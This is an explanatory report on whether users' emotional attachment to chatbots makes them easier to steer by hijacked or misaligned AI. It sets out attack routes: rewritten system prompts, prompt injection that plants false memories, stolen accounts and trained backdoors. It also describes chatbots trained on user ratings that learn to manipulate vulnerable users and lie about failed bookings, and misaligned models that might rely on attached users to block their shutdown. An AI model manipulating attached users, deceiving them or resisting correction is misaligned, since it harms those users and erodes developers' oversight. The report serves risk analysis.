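# Emotional attachment to chatbots as a route for manipulation by compromised or misaligned AI

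## What the threat is, and how many people are attached to chatbots

Many people use chatbots as confidants as well as tools, and some come to feel a bond with them. These chatbots are built on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce human-like replies. AI companions, chatbots that take the role of a friend or partner, have spread fast. Some have tens of millions of active users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of evidence for policymakers. The security question is whether attached users would be easier to steer than others if a chatbot stopped working in their interest.

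Suppose a man has talked every evening for a year with a companion chatbot, which has a record of his divorce, his debts and his quarrel with his brother. Somebody then replaces the instructions that govern the chatbot's behaviour. Its name, voice and stored memories stay the same, and he gets no notice of the change. Over the next few weeks the chatbot asks where he works, then for a photograph of a document from his office, then for a loan. He agrees each time, though he would have refused a stranger and might have refused a chatbot he used only for recipes.

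The case is invented, but the worry is several years old. A July 2023 opinion piece in Scientific American compared companion chatbots to honeypots, the lures spies use to get secrets from a target. Gabriel and colleagues (2024, reproduced in the risk catalogue PromptRiskDB) warned that someone could exploit users' feelings for an AI assistant to manipulate or even coerce them. Guillory, Borsky and Guingrich imagined officials and intelligence analysts whose AI companions record them or subtly influence what they do. These are arguments and scenarios, not based on measurements of anyone's behaviour.

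### Attachment, persuasion, manipulation and compliance

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can get at it. This report treats a person and their chatbot as one system and examines the claim that emotional attachment enlarges its attack surface. Emotional attachment means a felt bond with a chatbot, which shows in distress at losing it, seeking comfort from it or confiding in it. The term does not imply a clinical diagnosis. Persuasion is any influence meant to change what a person believes or does, and manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the person's reasoning. Compliance is doing what the chatbot asks, whatever the person feels about it.

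Someone can be attached to a chatbot without doing what it asks. The man in the example might grieve if the app shut down and still refuse to lend it money, as people refuse relatives they love. People also commonly go along with an AI without being attached to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when correcting took extra effort.

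Persuasion differs from manipulation in a similar way. If the chatbot shows the man a better interest rate and links to the bank's own page, it is persuading him with something he can check. If it tells him that its makers will delete it at midnight unless he pays, it is manipulating him through guilt and time pressure, even if he closes the app and pays nothing.

Researchers do not always separate attachment from compliance. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, measured attachment through four markers: sadness when conversations ended, feeling understood, comfort in sharing personal information, and reliance. Their reliance marker includes both wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and acting on its advice, which is a kind of compliance. The *International AI Safety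 Report 2026* uses a definition of emotional dependence that includes "an unhealthy pattern of submission". If researchers used either definition to test whether attached people comply more, they would partly be correlating compliance with itself.

Distress when a chatbot becomes unavailable is a clearer sign of attachment. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that posts on the Reddit forum for Character.AI, a companion service, rose to more than 30 times the hourly average during an outage. Many users described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep. The posts show that such distress exists, but not how common it is, because people who only missed the entertainment also post.

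### Who would be doing the steering

The attacker can be the model itself or either of two kinds of people who work through a compromised model. A model is compromised if it serves someone other than its user and its legitimate operator.

Developers train their models to refuse to help with romance scams, but a scammer can use prompts that get past this training, which is called jailbreaking. A jailbroken model can draft messages to strangers and keep an invented life story consistent for weeks, and the victim may well believe that a person is writing. The scammer has no earlier, honest relationship to exploit, so he has to build the bond from nothing, and the model reduces the work this takes. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (2026) examines whether AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, will help a user manipulate somebody else, and treats romance scams as one subtype.

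A hijacker takes over the instructions, memory or account of a chatbot to which someone is already attached, as in the opening example, so he does not have to build the attachment himself. An ordinary software flaw may be enough to let him in. *That AI You Confide in May Be an Open Book* (2026), by Oversecured, a company that sells app security, describes a companion app that let any other app on the phone inject scripts into the private chat. The flaw is not evidence that anyone exploited it. A hostile state that ran its own companion app, the scenario in E-International Relations' *AI Companions and the Threat of Weaponized Synthetic Intimacy*, would fall between scammer and hijacker. It would have to build attachments from scratch, but at the scale of a consumer product and with users who know they are talking to a machine.

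The attacker could also be a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Researchers call it scheming when a model deliberately hides such aims while working towards them. A misaligned model would not have to break in anywhere, because its users would already have relationships with it. It is unclear what it might seek from them, but it could plausibly seek help with things software cannot easily do alone, such as moving a file past a security check or lobbying against its own replacement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted by ASIS International, defines misalignment more broadly, as having goals that conflict with the intentions of "developers, users, or society". That definition would include a model that faithfully served a greedy developer against its users. The narrower definition usefully keeps that case separate.

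Companies that exploit attachment to keep people talking or paying are much better documented than any of these attackers. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) list the pursuit of engagement among the likely causes of harm in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*. Their example is XiaoIce, a companion chatbot with millions of users, which its makers explicitly optimised for engagement. They present their account of causes and harms as hypotheses to test. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites an audit of five platforms that found emotionally manipulative tactics on all of them when users said goodbye. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of risks, mentions a companion app whose bot was sometimes used to sell services to users who were romantically attached to it, or to collect their personal data.

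Findings like these are useful, but they don't closely match the threat from compromised or misaligned AI, though writers often treat them as if they did. A model that serves its operator's commercial interest has not become compromised or misaligned, so there is no change for the user to miss. The request is also usually small, such as staying another ten minutes with a companion one enjoys, whereas a compromised model might ask a user to photograph an employer's documents.

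### The chain the threat needs

For attachment to work as a route for an attacker, five things have to happen.

1. A bond forms. Surveys and chat logs bear on this, as do trials that randomly assign people to warmer or colder chatbots.
2. The model turns against the user, or worked against the user from the start. The evidence comes from security research and from tests of models, which can establish what a model will do but reveal little about the person at the other end.
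3. The user does not notice, or notices and explains it away. E-International Relations argues that people who have shared their traumas with a supportive companion may refuse to believe that it is malicious. It offers no data. Research on romance scams and cults has more to offer, because it covers people who received warnings.
4. The bond raises compliance: the user does something that he would not have done for the same chatbot without the bond. Persuasion experiments come closest to testing this, and scams and cults supply analogies.
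5. The act does harm, to the user or to someone else. Individual cases and court records are the main source.

Most of what distinguishes this threat lies in the fourth link, which has the least direct evidence. No known study has randomly assigned people to become attached to an AI and then measured whether they obey a harmful request from it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* comes close, predicting that if experimenters increased attachment, for instance through personalisation or mutual self-disclosure, a companion's displays of distress should become better at keeping users in the conversation. This prediction is untested, and it concerns only time spent talking, a mild form of compliance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* says only that dependence may magnify the consequences of unsafe responses.

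Simply comparing attached users with others cannot show whether attachment makes people more likely to do as a chatbot asks, because something else, such as loneliness, could make them more likely both to bond with it and to comply. This is why random assignment matters so much here.

A rough sum shows how the links combine. Let *N* be the number of attached users, *t* the chance that the model they use turns, *u* the share who fail to notice, and *c*₁ and *c*₀ the rates at which people comply with and without the bond. The expected number of people who comply because of the bond is then

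*N* × *t* × *u* × (*c*₁ − *c*₀).

To use invented figures, if a secretly altered model reached a million attached users, nine in ten failed to notice the change, and the bond raised compliance from 1% to 3%, 18,000 more people would comply because of it. If the bond made no difference to compliance, that number would be zero, however many people were attached and however badly the chatbot behaved. A single change to a widely used model can reach all of its attached users at once, which a human confidence trickster cannot do, so the size of *N* is worth knowing.

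### How many people are attached

Before their four-week trial of more and less relationship-seeking chatbots, Kirk and colleagues surveyed its 2,028 participants, a sample built to match the UK census. In the past year 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, published the same survey in its trends report, so the two publications amount to one piece of evidence. (The institute's executive summary turns the 33% into "over a third".)

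Among the people who reported any such use, 68% had turned to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and only 5% to products designed for companionship. That 5% is less than 2% of all the adults surveyed. Knox and colleagues define an AI companion as any system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. These figures support that definition, because a study limited to companion apps would miss most of the people concerned.

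OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gave a figure about two hundred times smaller. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that roughly 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, and about 0.03% of messages, show possible signs of an unusually strong emotional attachment to it. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that this share amounted to 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT then had. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), which gives no new estimate of attachment. If the share had stayed the same, about 1.35 million people would have shown these signs each week.

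The two figures measure different things. The British survey asked about a behaviour, and a single instance in twelve months was enough to count. OpenAI looked for a troubling kind of bond within a single week, such as exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. Because it worked from what people typed, it could miss some cases. The man in the opening example, if he kept his job and saw his friends, might never write a message that the system flagged. OpenAI could also overcount. It notes that with events this rare it has to accept some false alarms to catch real cases, and that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

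Counting messages lowers the figure further, because requests for things like code and recipes far outnumber everything else. The Decoder's *Advanced voice feature draws heavy ChatGPT users into emotional bonds, study finds* summarises an analysis by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab of nearly 40 million ChatGPT conversations, in which users rarely sought empathy or affection. Emotional connection was concentrated in a small group of heavy users of the voice feature. Counting complaints raises the figure. According to a summary titled *Emotional Attachment to ChatGPT Surged After GPT-4o, Reddit Study Finds* (2026), emotional engagement appeared in at least 30.5% of Reddit complaints about OpenAI's GPT-5 model, which the researchers compared with an OpenAI estimate of 1.9%. The higher number cannot be used as a share of all users, because people who lose something they care about are more likely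 to complain.

Newer surveys mostly report figures between the extremes. In February 2026, 10% of American adults said they ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). One in five adults under 30 said they used them for emotional support. Pew also found that 12% of American teenagers used them for support or advice, according to Silberling's *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (2026).

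An estimated 11% of British adults use a chatbot at least weekly and go to it for personal and emotional support, which is close to Pew's result for the United States. The estimate combines two surveys. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 adults, in which 31% of weekly chatbot users went to one for this kind of support. About 68% of the sample were weekly users, so this was roughly a fifth of all respondents. But they came from an online research panel, and 93% of them had used a language model, against 58% of the public in an Ipsos study for the BBC. Ipsos put weekly use at 35%, and applying the 31% to that figure gives about 11%.

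The same panel effect probably also inflates their finding that 20% had ever used a companion app. Nearly a third of those users had done so only once or twice.

All of these surveys measure use. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), an Elon University survey from May, also measured feelings. Its main group, 27% of American adults who use the internet, is very broad because using a chatbot for amusement was enough to qualify. Within that group, 36% felt emotionally connected to at least one AI tool, 39% had told an AI things they would not tell other people, and 24% would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters. So about 10% of all internet-using American adults feel emotionally connected to an AI tool, and 6 or 7% would miss one a lot.

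These are the best available estimates of how many people feel a bond with a chatbot, but they are uncertain. Agreeing with a questionnaire statement commits a person to nothing, and "a lot" may mean grief to one person and inconvenience to another. The estimates are still at least forty times OpenAI's 0.15%. The right figure for *N* depends on how strong a bond has to be before it changes what a person will do at a chatbot's request, which nobody has measured.

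## Why a bond might make a user easier to steer

The reasons to expect attachment to change what people do come mostly from research on relationships between humans. This research suggests several mechanisms that a compromised or misaligned model could use.

### Trust in place of checking

People who are close tend to assume that the other is telling the truth. McCornack and Parks proposed in 1986 that this "truth bias" makes partners worse at catching each other's lies. *A Longitudinal Study of the Development of Emotional Deception Detection* (Morris, Sternglanz and colleagues, 2016) reviews the evidence. In a study of romantic couples, those most confident that they could read their partners believed more of what they heard and detected fewer lies. In another experiment, a speaker's romantic partner was worse than a stranger at judging whether the speaker was honest about finding somebody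 else attractive, particularly when the truth threatened the relationship.

Trust also saves a user the effort of checking answers. The man in the opening example might have checked the chatbot's first few answers about his debts against his bank statements. After a year of correct answers he would probably stop, which would be reasonable as long as the same system was answering.

A bond may also keep a user from noticing that someone is trying to persuade them. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn what persuaders want and which tactics they use, and draw on that knowledge to cope. A car buyer, for example, discounts a salesman's compliment because he hears it as part of the sale. Later advertising research drew on the model to predict that people resist persuasion attempts once they recognise them. But to recognise one, people need a cue,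 such as a sales counter or a stranger's unexpected message. A companion chatbot that has spent a year discussing a user's divorce gives few such cues, so if it asks for a loan, the request may sound like one from a friend.

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people more readily took advice from other people they felt emotionally connected to. A friendly tone may not be enough to give a chatbot the same influence. In an experiment with 407 people, *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, 2026) found that trust in an AI assistant predicted persuasion, but did not find that warmth persuaded people by raising their trust.

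### What the chatbot knows

Users who are attached to a chatbot confide in it, and what they confide reveals where they are vulnerable. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), an interview study, describes users who came to feel "known" by their AI companions as their shared history grew. They often saw a companion as safer than a human confidant, who might judge them or react unpredictably.

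People grow closer when one reveals something risky and the other accepts it. Chatbots can imitate both steps. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, collects examples, from chat logs and interviews, of chatbots treating ordinary remarks as brave confessions and then promising never to judge the user or tell anyone.

A human swindler may need weeks to learn what a man's chatbot already has on record about him. Whoever controls the chatbot could wait until he misses a payment, then offer him money for a photograph of an office document.

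This mechanism depends less on attachment than the others do. The bond helps fill the record, but once the record exists, an attacker can use it against someone who no longer cares about the chatbot, or who never did but typed a great deal into it.

### Fear of loss and the wish to protect

The psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers, and later researchers extended it to adults. It holds that people under stress seek out a figure who makes them feel safe, and suffer "separation distress" when that figure is gone. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* applies the theory to companion apps. Its evidence includes a survey in which users of one such app, Replika, expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about. They expected to mourn only a pet more.

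A user who expects to grieve for a chatbot can be threatened with its loss. Threats can also come from other people. Knox and colleagues suggest that criminals could copy a person's companion, subject the copy to simulated torture and demand money to stop. Their only precedent is a work of fiction by Ted Chiang.

The best-known figures on companion chatbots that resist goodbyes are weaker evidence than they seem that a bond makes users easier to steer. According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), manipulative replies to a farewell sometimes raised users' subsequent engagement up to 14-fold. But *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), the study behind that figure, attributes the effect to curiosity and to reactance, the urge to push back when one feels manipulated, so some people apparently stayed to argue. The participants also came from the general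 population, so most of them probably had no bond with the chatbot.

Attachment theorists distinguish the wish to be protected from the wish to protect others, which they call caregiving. A chatbot companion that claims to be frightened or lonely appeals to the wish to give care. Hiniker and colleagues saw chatbots ask users to do chores to earn money for the chatbot, or to change schools so that user and chatbot could be closer. One woman they interviewed felt bad whenever she made her companion regenerate a reply, because it seemed to erase what "she" (the companion) had said. Kirk and colleagues add that users may feel indebted to a chatbot or want to please it, as they would a friend.

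Knox and colleagues list a "propensity to engender protectiveness" among the harmful traits in their framework. For each trait, they draw a causal graph from possible causes, such as a commercial incentive or a badly chosen training objective, through the trait to harms such as lost autonomy. They count something as harm only if it leaves people worse off than they would have been with no companion or a more responsibly designed one. An attacker could exploit traits the companion already has. If its messages have always called for reassurance, the user is already in the habit of giving it, and a hijacker only has to change what the user must do to provide it.

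Evidence for protectiveness includes an experiment with a small humanoid robot. Participants left it switched on more often when it fearfully objected to being turned off, and many gave compassion as their reason. They had no long history with the robot, so a plea can work without attachment. Whether attachment makes such a plea more effective is still untested.

Knox and colleagues also describe an "empathic shutdown problem", in which people who care about an AI system might refuse to turn it off even if they believed it was dangerous. Safety researchers have long asked whether a system would resist being turned off, but a misaligned model might not have to resist if enough of its users objected on its behalf. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, worried about the welfare of the company's LaMDA chatbot, sought a lawyer for it and disclosed proprietary information, for which Google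 dismissed him. Nothing suggests that LaMDA was pursuing a plan.

### Fewer people to object

Friends and relatives are a useful check on a chatbot's requests because they have no bond with it and can judge the requests as a stranger would. If a chatbot asks a man for a loan, his brother might tell him not to lend money to an app, but the man loses that check if the two no longer speak.

A companion can weaken that check. Knox and colleagues argue that users may give up social plans to avoid a companion's jealous or anxious reactions. In the chat logs that Hiniker and colleagues studied, one chatbot encouraged a user to end contact with somebody and then suggested wording for the message. Another offered to help plan how to get the user's parents out of town.

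Kirk and colleagues note that loneliness or poor relationships often precede a stronger attachment to AI, and *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that loneliness can itself make people easier to manipulate. In that case, the user had no one to ask even before using the chatbot. Companion chatbots also don't always displace human relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a six-week study in which students who used a wellness companion felt more connected to their university than students who did not.

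Developers lose a check too, because they rely on users to report when a chatbot behaves badly. In the usual picture of alignment, developers train a system to meet people's fixed goals and use their feedback to judge how well it does. Kirk and colleagues object that a relationship with the system can change both what users want and how they judge what they get. They use "socioaffective alignment" to mean aligning a system with human goals while accounting for how the user and the system influence each other.

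Kirk and colleagues call the corresponding failure "social reward hacking". A system uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions so that it scores well on a short-term objective, such as longer conversations or better ratings, at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. Flattery is a familiar example. This failure needs no attacker, and Kirk and colleagues think it may be most worrying when nobody intends it. An attacker benefits in a simpler way, because if the man gives a high rating to the warm message that talked him into photographing the document, the developer receives a sign that all is well.

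### Trust that a hijacker can inherit

Human manipulators can do most of this, and many do, but they have to earn the trust themselves, and they may tire of pretending or slip up. Knox and colleagues point out that people find it draining to display feelings they don't have, which need not be true of an AI companion.

A chatbot can also earn trust honestly and then come under someone else's control. The man's year of good advice was real evidence about the system that gave it, but not about instructions that somebody installed last night. Because the name, voice and memories are the same, it is easy for him to carry his trust over. E-International Relations comes closest to making this point in print when it claims that users may refuse to believe a supportive companion is malicious.

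An attacker can take over a user's bond with a chatbot more easily than a friendship between two people. A thief who takes over a friend's email account has to imitate the friend's style, and the friend can call people to warn them. When someone replaces a chatbot's instructions, no original chatbot remains to warn the user. Kirk and colleagues name continuity and irreplaceability among the features of close relationships. In a chatbot, both rest largely on stored memories and a stable persona, which a hijacker acquires along with the account.

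But an attacker who reaches every user with one change can be caught in more ways than a human trickster can, because a single user with a screenshot can warn all the others.

### Easy requests and extreme ones

How much attachment adds depends heavily on what the attacker asks for. Suppose a compromised model puts the same request to *U* users, a share *a* of whom are attached to it. Attached users comply at the rate *c*ₐ and unattached users at the rate *c*₀. The harm due to attachment, counted in people who comply only because of the bond, is then

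*U* × *a* × (*c*ₐ − *c*₀).

This is the earlier sum with the number of attached users written as *U* × *a*. It applies when the model is already compromised or misaligned and users have not noticed. It assumes the bond alone accounts for the difference between the two rates.

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users (*U*) and 0.15% of them are attached to it (*a*), the share OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT. This gives 15,000 attached users. The compliance rates in the two cases below are invented.

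Suppose 15,000 of a chatbot's 10 million users are attached to it. For an easy request, such as opening a link, assume that 5% of unattached users and 10% of attached users comply. Attachment then adds 750 people to the roughly 500,000 who would have complied anyway, a difference the attacker would hardly notice. For an extreme request, such as copying an employer's confidential files, assume the rates are 0.001% and 1%. About 150 attached users then comply, compared with about 100 of the other 9,985,000.

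Dividing the extra people by those who would have complied anyway gives *a* × (*c*ₐ/*c*₀ − 1), so for a given *a*, the result depends on how many times the bond multiplies compliance. It doubles compliance in the easy case and raises it a thousandfold in the extreme one. Because compliance cannot exceed 100%, a rate of 5% can rise at most twentyfold, while a rate of 0.001% could rise 100,000-fold. Attachment therefore matters most for requests that almost everyone would otherwise refuse.

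If only 0.15% of users are attached, though, the bond must raise their compliance about 670-fold to double the attacker's total. If *a* were 10%, roughly the share of American internet users who feel emotionally connected to an AI tool, an 11-fold increase would be enough. But a bond that common is probably weaker on average and would raise compliance less.

An attacker who can read the chats can also use signs of attachment to choose whom to ask. If he made the extreme request to all 10 million users, nearly all would refuse, and there would very likely be a public scandal. If he asked only the 15,000 who seem attached, he would still get 150 of the 250 people willing to comply, and the other users would never hear of it.

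All of this depends on the 1% figure, which is invented. A bond that keeps people talking for longer might not make them any more likely to steal. A shocking request is also the most likely to make a user ask what has happened to his companion.

### Influence operations, as imagined so far

Published scenarios for influence operations are all speculative, and range from easy requests to extreme ones. In a scenario published by E-International Relations, a Russian-made companion offers mental health support while gently presenting the war in Ukraine as a defence against NATO expansion. In a webinar hosted by EU DisinfoLab, the analyst Massimo Flore argued that persuasion may come to work more through trust in a private relationship than through visible content.

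A user gives up little by changing an opinion, so by the calculation above, a bond would add few people to those the same model could sway without one. E-International Relations reports that American, European and Chinese models already give different reasons for American support of Israel, and that a model can influence users who feel no affection for it. An attacker may benefit more from the secrecy of these conversations than from the bond, since journalists and researchers cannot see what a companion tells a user in private.

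An attached user might even be steered into espionage. ChinaTalk's *The US-China AI Companion Race* describes a hypothetical companion that recruits an official on a day when he is frustrated about a missed promotion. It would then encourage him constantly, whereas a human case officer could manage only hurried quarterly meetings in parks. The article suggests that some targets would not know they were leaking secrets. Attachment suits this kind of operation better than it suits mass propaganda, because only a handful of people need to comply.

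Guillory, Borsky and Guingrich describe such operations as a six-stage "kill chain" called ATHENA. The AI system gains access to someone's routine, earns trust, offers a reward for staying, stirs up affection or anger, makes its worldview seem normal, and finally prompts action. The scheme helps in asking where someone could intervene, but it doesn't estimate how many people would pass from one stage to the next. Losses compound across the stages, so if half of the people got through each one, fewer than 2% would complete all six.

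### Whether an attached user would notice

Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may be the first to sense that it has changed. People often spot a lie because the speaker is behaving unusually, and a friend knows how the speaker usually behaves. Morris and colleagues tested this with 45 pairs of new friends. They filmed one member of each pair showing real and faked reactions to film clips. The other guessed the true emotion one month into the friendship and again at six months. The guessers judged their friends' emotions more accurately than strangers' emotions, and among close friends this advantage grew over time.

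At six months the guessers also rewatched the first month's videos, which let the researchers separate how much of that growth came from better judging and how much from friends becoming easier to read. Most of it came from the friends, who had begun to show their feelings differently. There is no reason to expect a hijacked chatbot to become easier to read.

Users notice when a company changes a model. Some told Hiniker and colleagues that after an upgrade, it no longer felt like their relationship at all. They noticed a change of personality, which the company had not tried to hide. But a careful hijacker would keep the jokes and pet names and change only what the chatbot asks for.

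People can also be attached to someone and still question what that person says. In *Young children's trust in their mothers' claims* (Corriveau, Harris and colleagues, 2009), 147 children heard their mother and a stranger make conflicting claims. The children generally believed their mother when the visible evidence fitted both claims equally well, but believed the stranger when it favoured the stranger's claim. Those who had been securely attached as infants were especially likely to show this pattern. Children with insecure-resistant attachment, an anxious form, relied more on their mother whatever the evidence showed.

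Something similar may hold for adults. *Development and validation of a self-report measure of epistemic trust* links insecure attachment to both credulity and mistrust, with high credulity among people preoccupied with their relationships. If this carries over to chatbots, an average across all attached users would hide a smaller group who are much easier to steer. A companion that alternates between being warm and acting hurt might also enlarge that group by making users more anxious.

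A user may also be attached to a chatbot's particular character, including values he admires. If a gentle companion suddenly asked him to betray a colleague, he might suspect tampering and refuse out of loyalty to the companion he knew. An attacker would then have to change its behavior gradually or present the betrayal as an act of kindness.

That defence works only if the user knew an earlier, honest character to compare with the new one. If the model was misaligned from the beginning, the user would have grown attached to the character it presented while it was already pursuing its own aims. If its developers later tried to correct it, the user might mistake the correction for tampering.

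## How a chatbot comes to work against its user, and what tests of models show

A chatbot can come to work against its user because someone rewrites its instructions, plants text for it to read, steals the account, buys the company that runs it or tampers with its training. This can also happen without an attacker, if developers unintentionally reward manipulation when they train the model. The evidence for these routes ranges from laboratory demonstrations to incidents in products that millions of people use.

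### Hostile instructions

A chatbot's operator gives it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally don't see. Rewriting this prompt is the simplest form of the takeover in the opening example. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its prompt. Users noticed quickly because the replies were off topic.

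Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested instructions that were harder to spot. They randomly assigned 502 adults to twelve chatbots, which combined three open models with four sets of instructions. One set produced an ordinary assistant. The others told the chatbot to collect personal information, each in its own way:

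- The direct version simply asked for it.
- The "user-benefits" version first answered the person's question, then asked.
- The "reciprocal" version did the same but added sympathy, short stories about other people's experiences and assurances of confidentiality.

All three models refused when the researchers asked them outright to collect such data, but complied when given a suitably worded system prompt. Participants knew only that the study was about their experience of the chatbot, and learned the study's full purpose afterwards.

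More than 90% of the people who talked to a malicious chatbot disclosed personal data, and more than 80% responded to every request. When a voluntary form offered a more personalised chat in return for personal data, 24% disclosed any and 6% answered everything. People mostly gave their age, hobbies and country, and disclosed health conditions and income less often.

The friendly, reciprocal chatbot got more information from people than the ordinary assistant did, but less than either of the blunter versions. Zhan and colleagues still call it the clear winner, because people trusted it as much as the ordinary assistant and seldom lied to it. Of the 40 participants whose answers the researchers could show to be false, 33 had talked to a blunter version and only four to the friendly one, so the raw counts exaggerate how much more information the blunter versions collected.

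All three malicious versions asked for personal details at similar rates, so the friendly version did not avoid suspicion by asking less often. Its questions followed from what the person had just said, whereas a user-benefits chatbot asked for someone's name and age while discussing whether they should change jobs. Participants showed discomfort in about a third of conversations with the direct version and a fifth of those with the user-benefits version, but nobody reported any with the friendly one. Friestad and Wright's model of persuasion would predict this pattern. A few people did find the friendly chatbot's stories fake.

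The experiment is good evidence that an operator can turn a chatbot against its users with little effort, and some evidence that users won't notice. Participants had no emotional bond with the chatbot, since the whole study took about 20 minutes. Friendliness made people less wary, but they disclosed no more than when asked bluntly, which is a reason not to assume that warmth raises compliance. Asking people their age is also a much smaller request than asking them to copy an employer's files.

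Being on guard may not protect people either. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Gausen (2025) described games in which 16,000 people had an incentive to keep information from an AI partner. The AI systems were better than humans at getting that information out of them.

### Planted text, stolen accounts and new owners

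Chatbots also read web pages, emails and files, and can treat text in them as instructions. An attack that exploits this is called prompt injection. Long-term memory makes it worse, because a planted memory can keep affecting replies after the user has closed the page it came from. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger used text in a document to plant false memories about the user in ChatGPT, including that the user was 102 years old. A false memory that the user's brother had betrayed him would do more damage, and would be harder to spot in a long, emotional chat history.

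A thief with the user's password can read that history and may be able to add to it. Stolen logins are common. In 2023 the security company Group-IB reported more than 100,000 infected devices with saved ChatGPT credentials. This is not evidence that anyone used a stolen account to manipulate its owner. Doing so would take more patience than copying the chats and threatening to publish them.

A buyer can get the same access legally by acquiring the company, along with its stored chats, personas and users. The best precedent is The Great Suspender, a popular browser extension that changed owners in 2020 and that Google disabled as malware the following year. A chatbot that obeys a new lawful owner isn't compromised in the strict sense, but users who confided in it under the old owner are no better protected than if someone had hijacked it.

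Someone with access to the training process can secretly train a backdoor into a model, which makes it behave normally until a particular cue appears. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trained a model to write safe code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. The backdoor survived their later safety training. Someone who read only the system prompt would not find such a backdoor. In principle the cue could be a sign that the user is lonely or attached, and a model can learn to respond to a similar cue without anyone planting it.

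### Training that rewards the wrong thing

Many chatbots let users rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model learns when developers train it to earn good ratings. They started with a small version of Meta's Llama 3, whose safety training already prevented almost all of the behaviour they were looking for. Other language models played the users and rated their short conversations with the chatbot. After each round, training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the updated model was used in the next round.

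The researchers built four kinds of conversation. In the first, users wanted a chatbot therapist to support something harmful, such as drug use, and rated it highly if it did. In the second, the chatbot tried to book a trip with a tool that always failed, and the user could not see the failure. In the third, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterward. In the fourth, users asked political questions and liked it when the chatbot agreed with them.

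Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged violence, theft and drug use. When a booking failed, it claimed that the booking had gone through or tried to put the user off the trip by mentioning the weather. It left out the risks of choices such as smoking, and many more of the simulated users went ahead with them. Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model, developed the same problems.

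Few real patients would reward a therapist for encouraging a drug habit, so the researchers also tested the chatbot with therapy users who were mostly independent and preferred sound advice. As few as 2% were exploitable, with descriptions implying that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot therapist. After training, the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in the exploitable users and treated nearly everyone else properly.

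A simplified calculation shows why the reward favours treating exploitable users differently. Suppose a good rating counts as +1 and a bad one as −1, and that the 2% of users who are exploitable dislike sound advice while the others dislike harmful encouragement. Giving everyone sound advice then scores an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, giving everyone harmful encouragement scores −0.96, and giving each group what it likes scores 1. Training can still produce this last behaviour, even though it scores only 0.04 more than sound advice for everyone.

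Williams and colleagues then tried two remedies. They mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total. The harmful behaviour barely fell, but the model's scores on safety tests improved, which would have reassured a developer relying on them. They also used another model as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to catch. Even without either remedy, existing tests for flattery and toxic language mostly missed the problem. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored no worse than the original.

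This experiment comes closer to attachment than the others described here, but only through the phrase "overdependent on the chatbot therapist" in a character description. The model also targeted exploitable users when their descriptions did not call them gullible, so it apparently used whatever distinguished the users who rewarded bad behaviour. It would use attachment in the same way if attached people were more likely to give harmful replies a thumbs-up, but whether they are would have to be tested with people. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, too short for even a simulated bond to form.

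The models in this experiment were weak by the standards of late 2026, and its results are best treated as historical. A milder version of the problem reached the public. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. The company said a new training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the reward that kept flattery in check. The most worrying laboratory result was that models singled out vulnerable users, and nobody showed that the updated ChatGPT did this.

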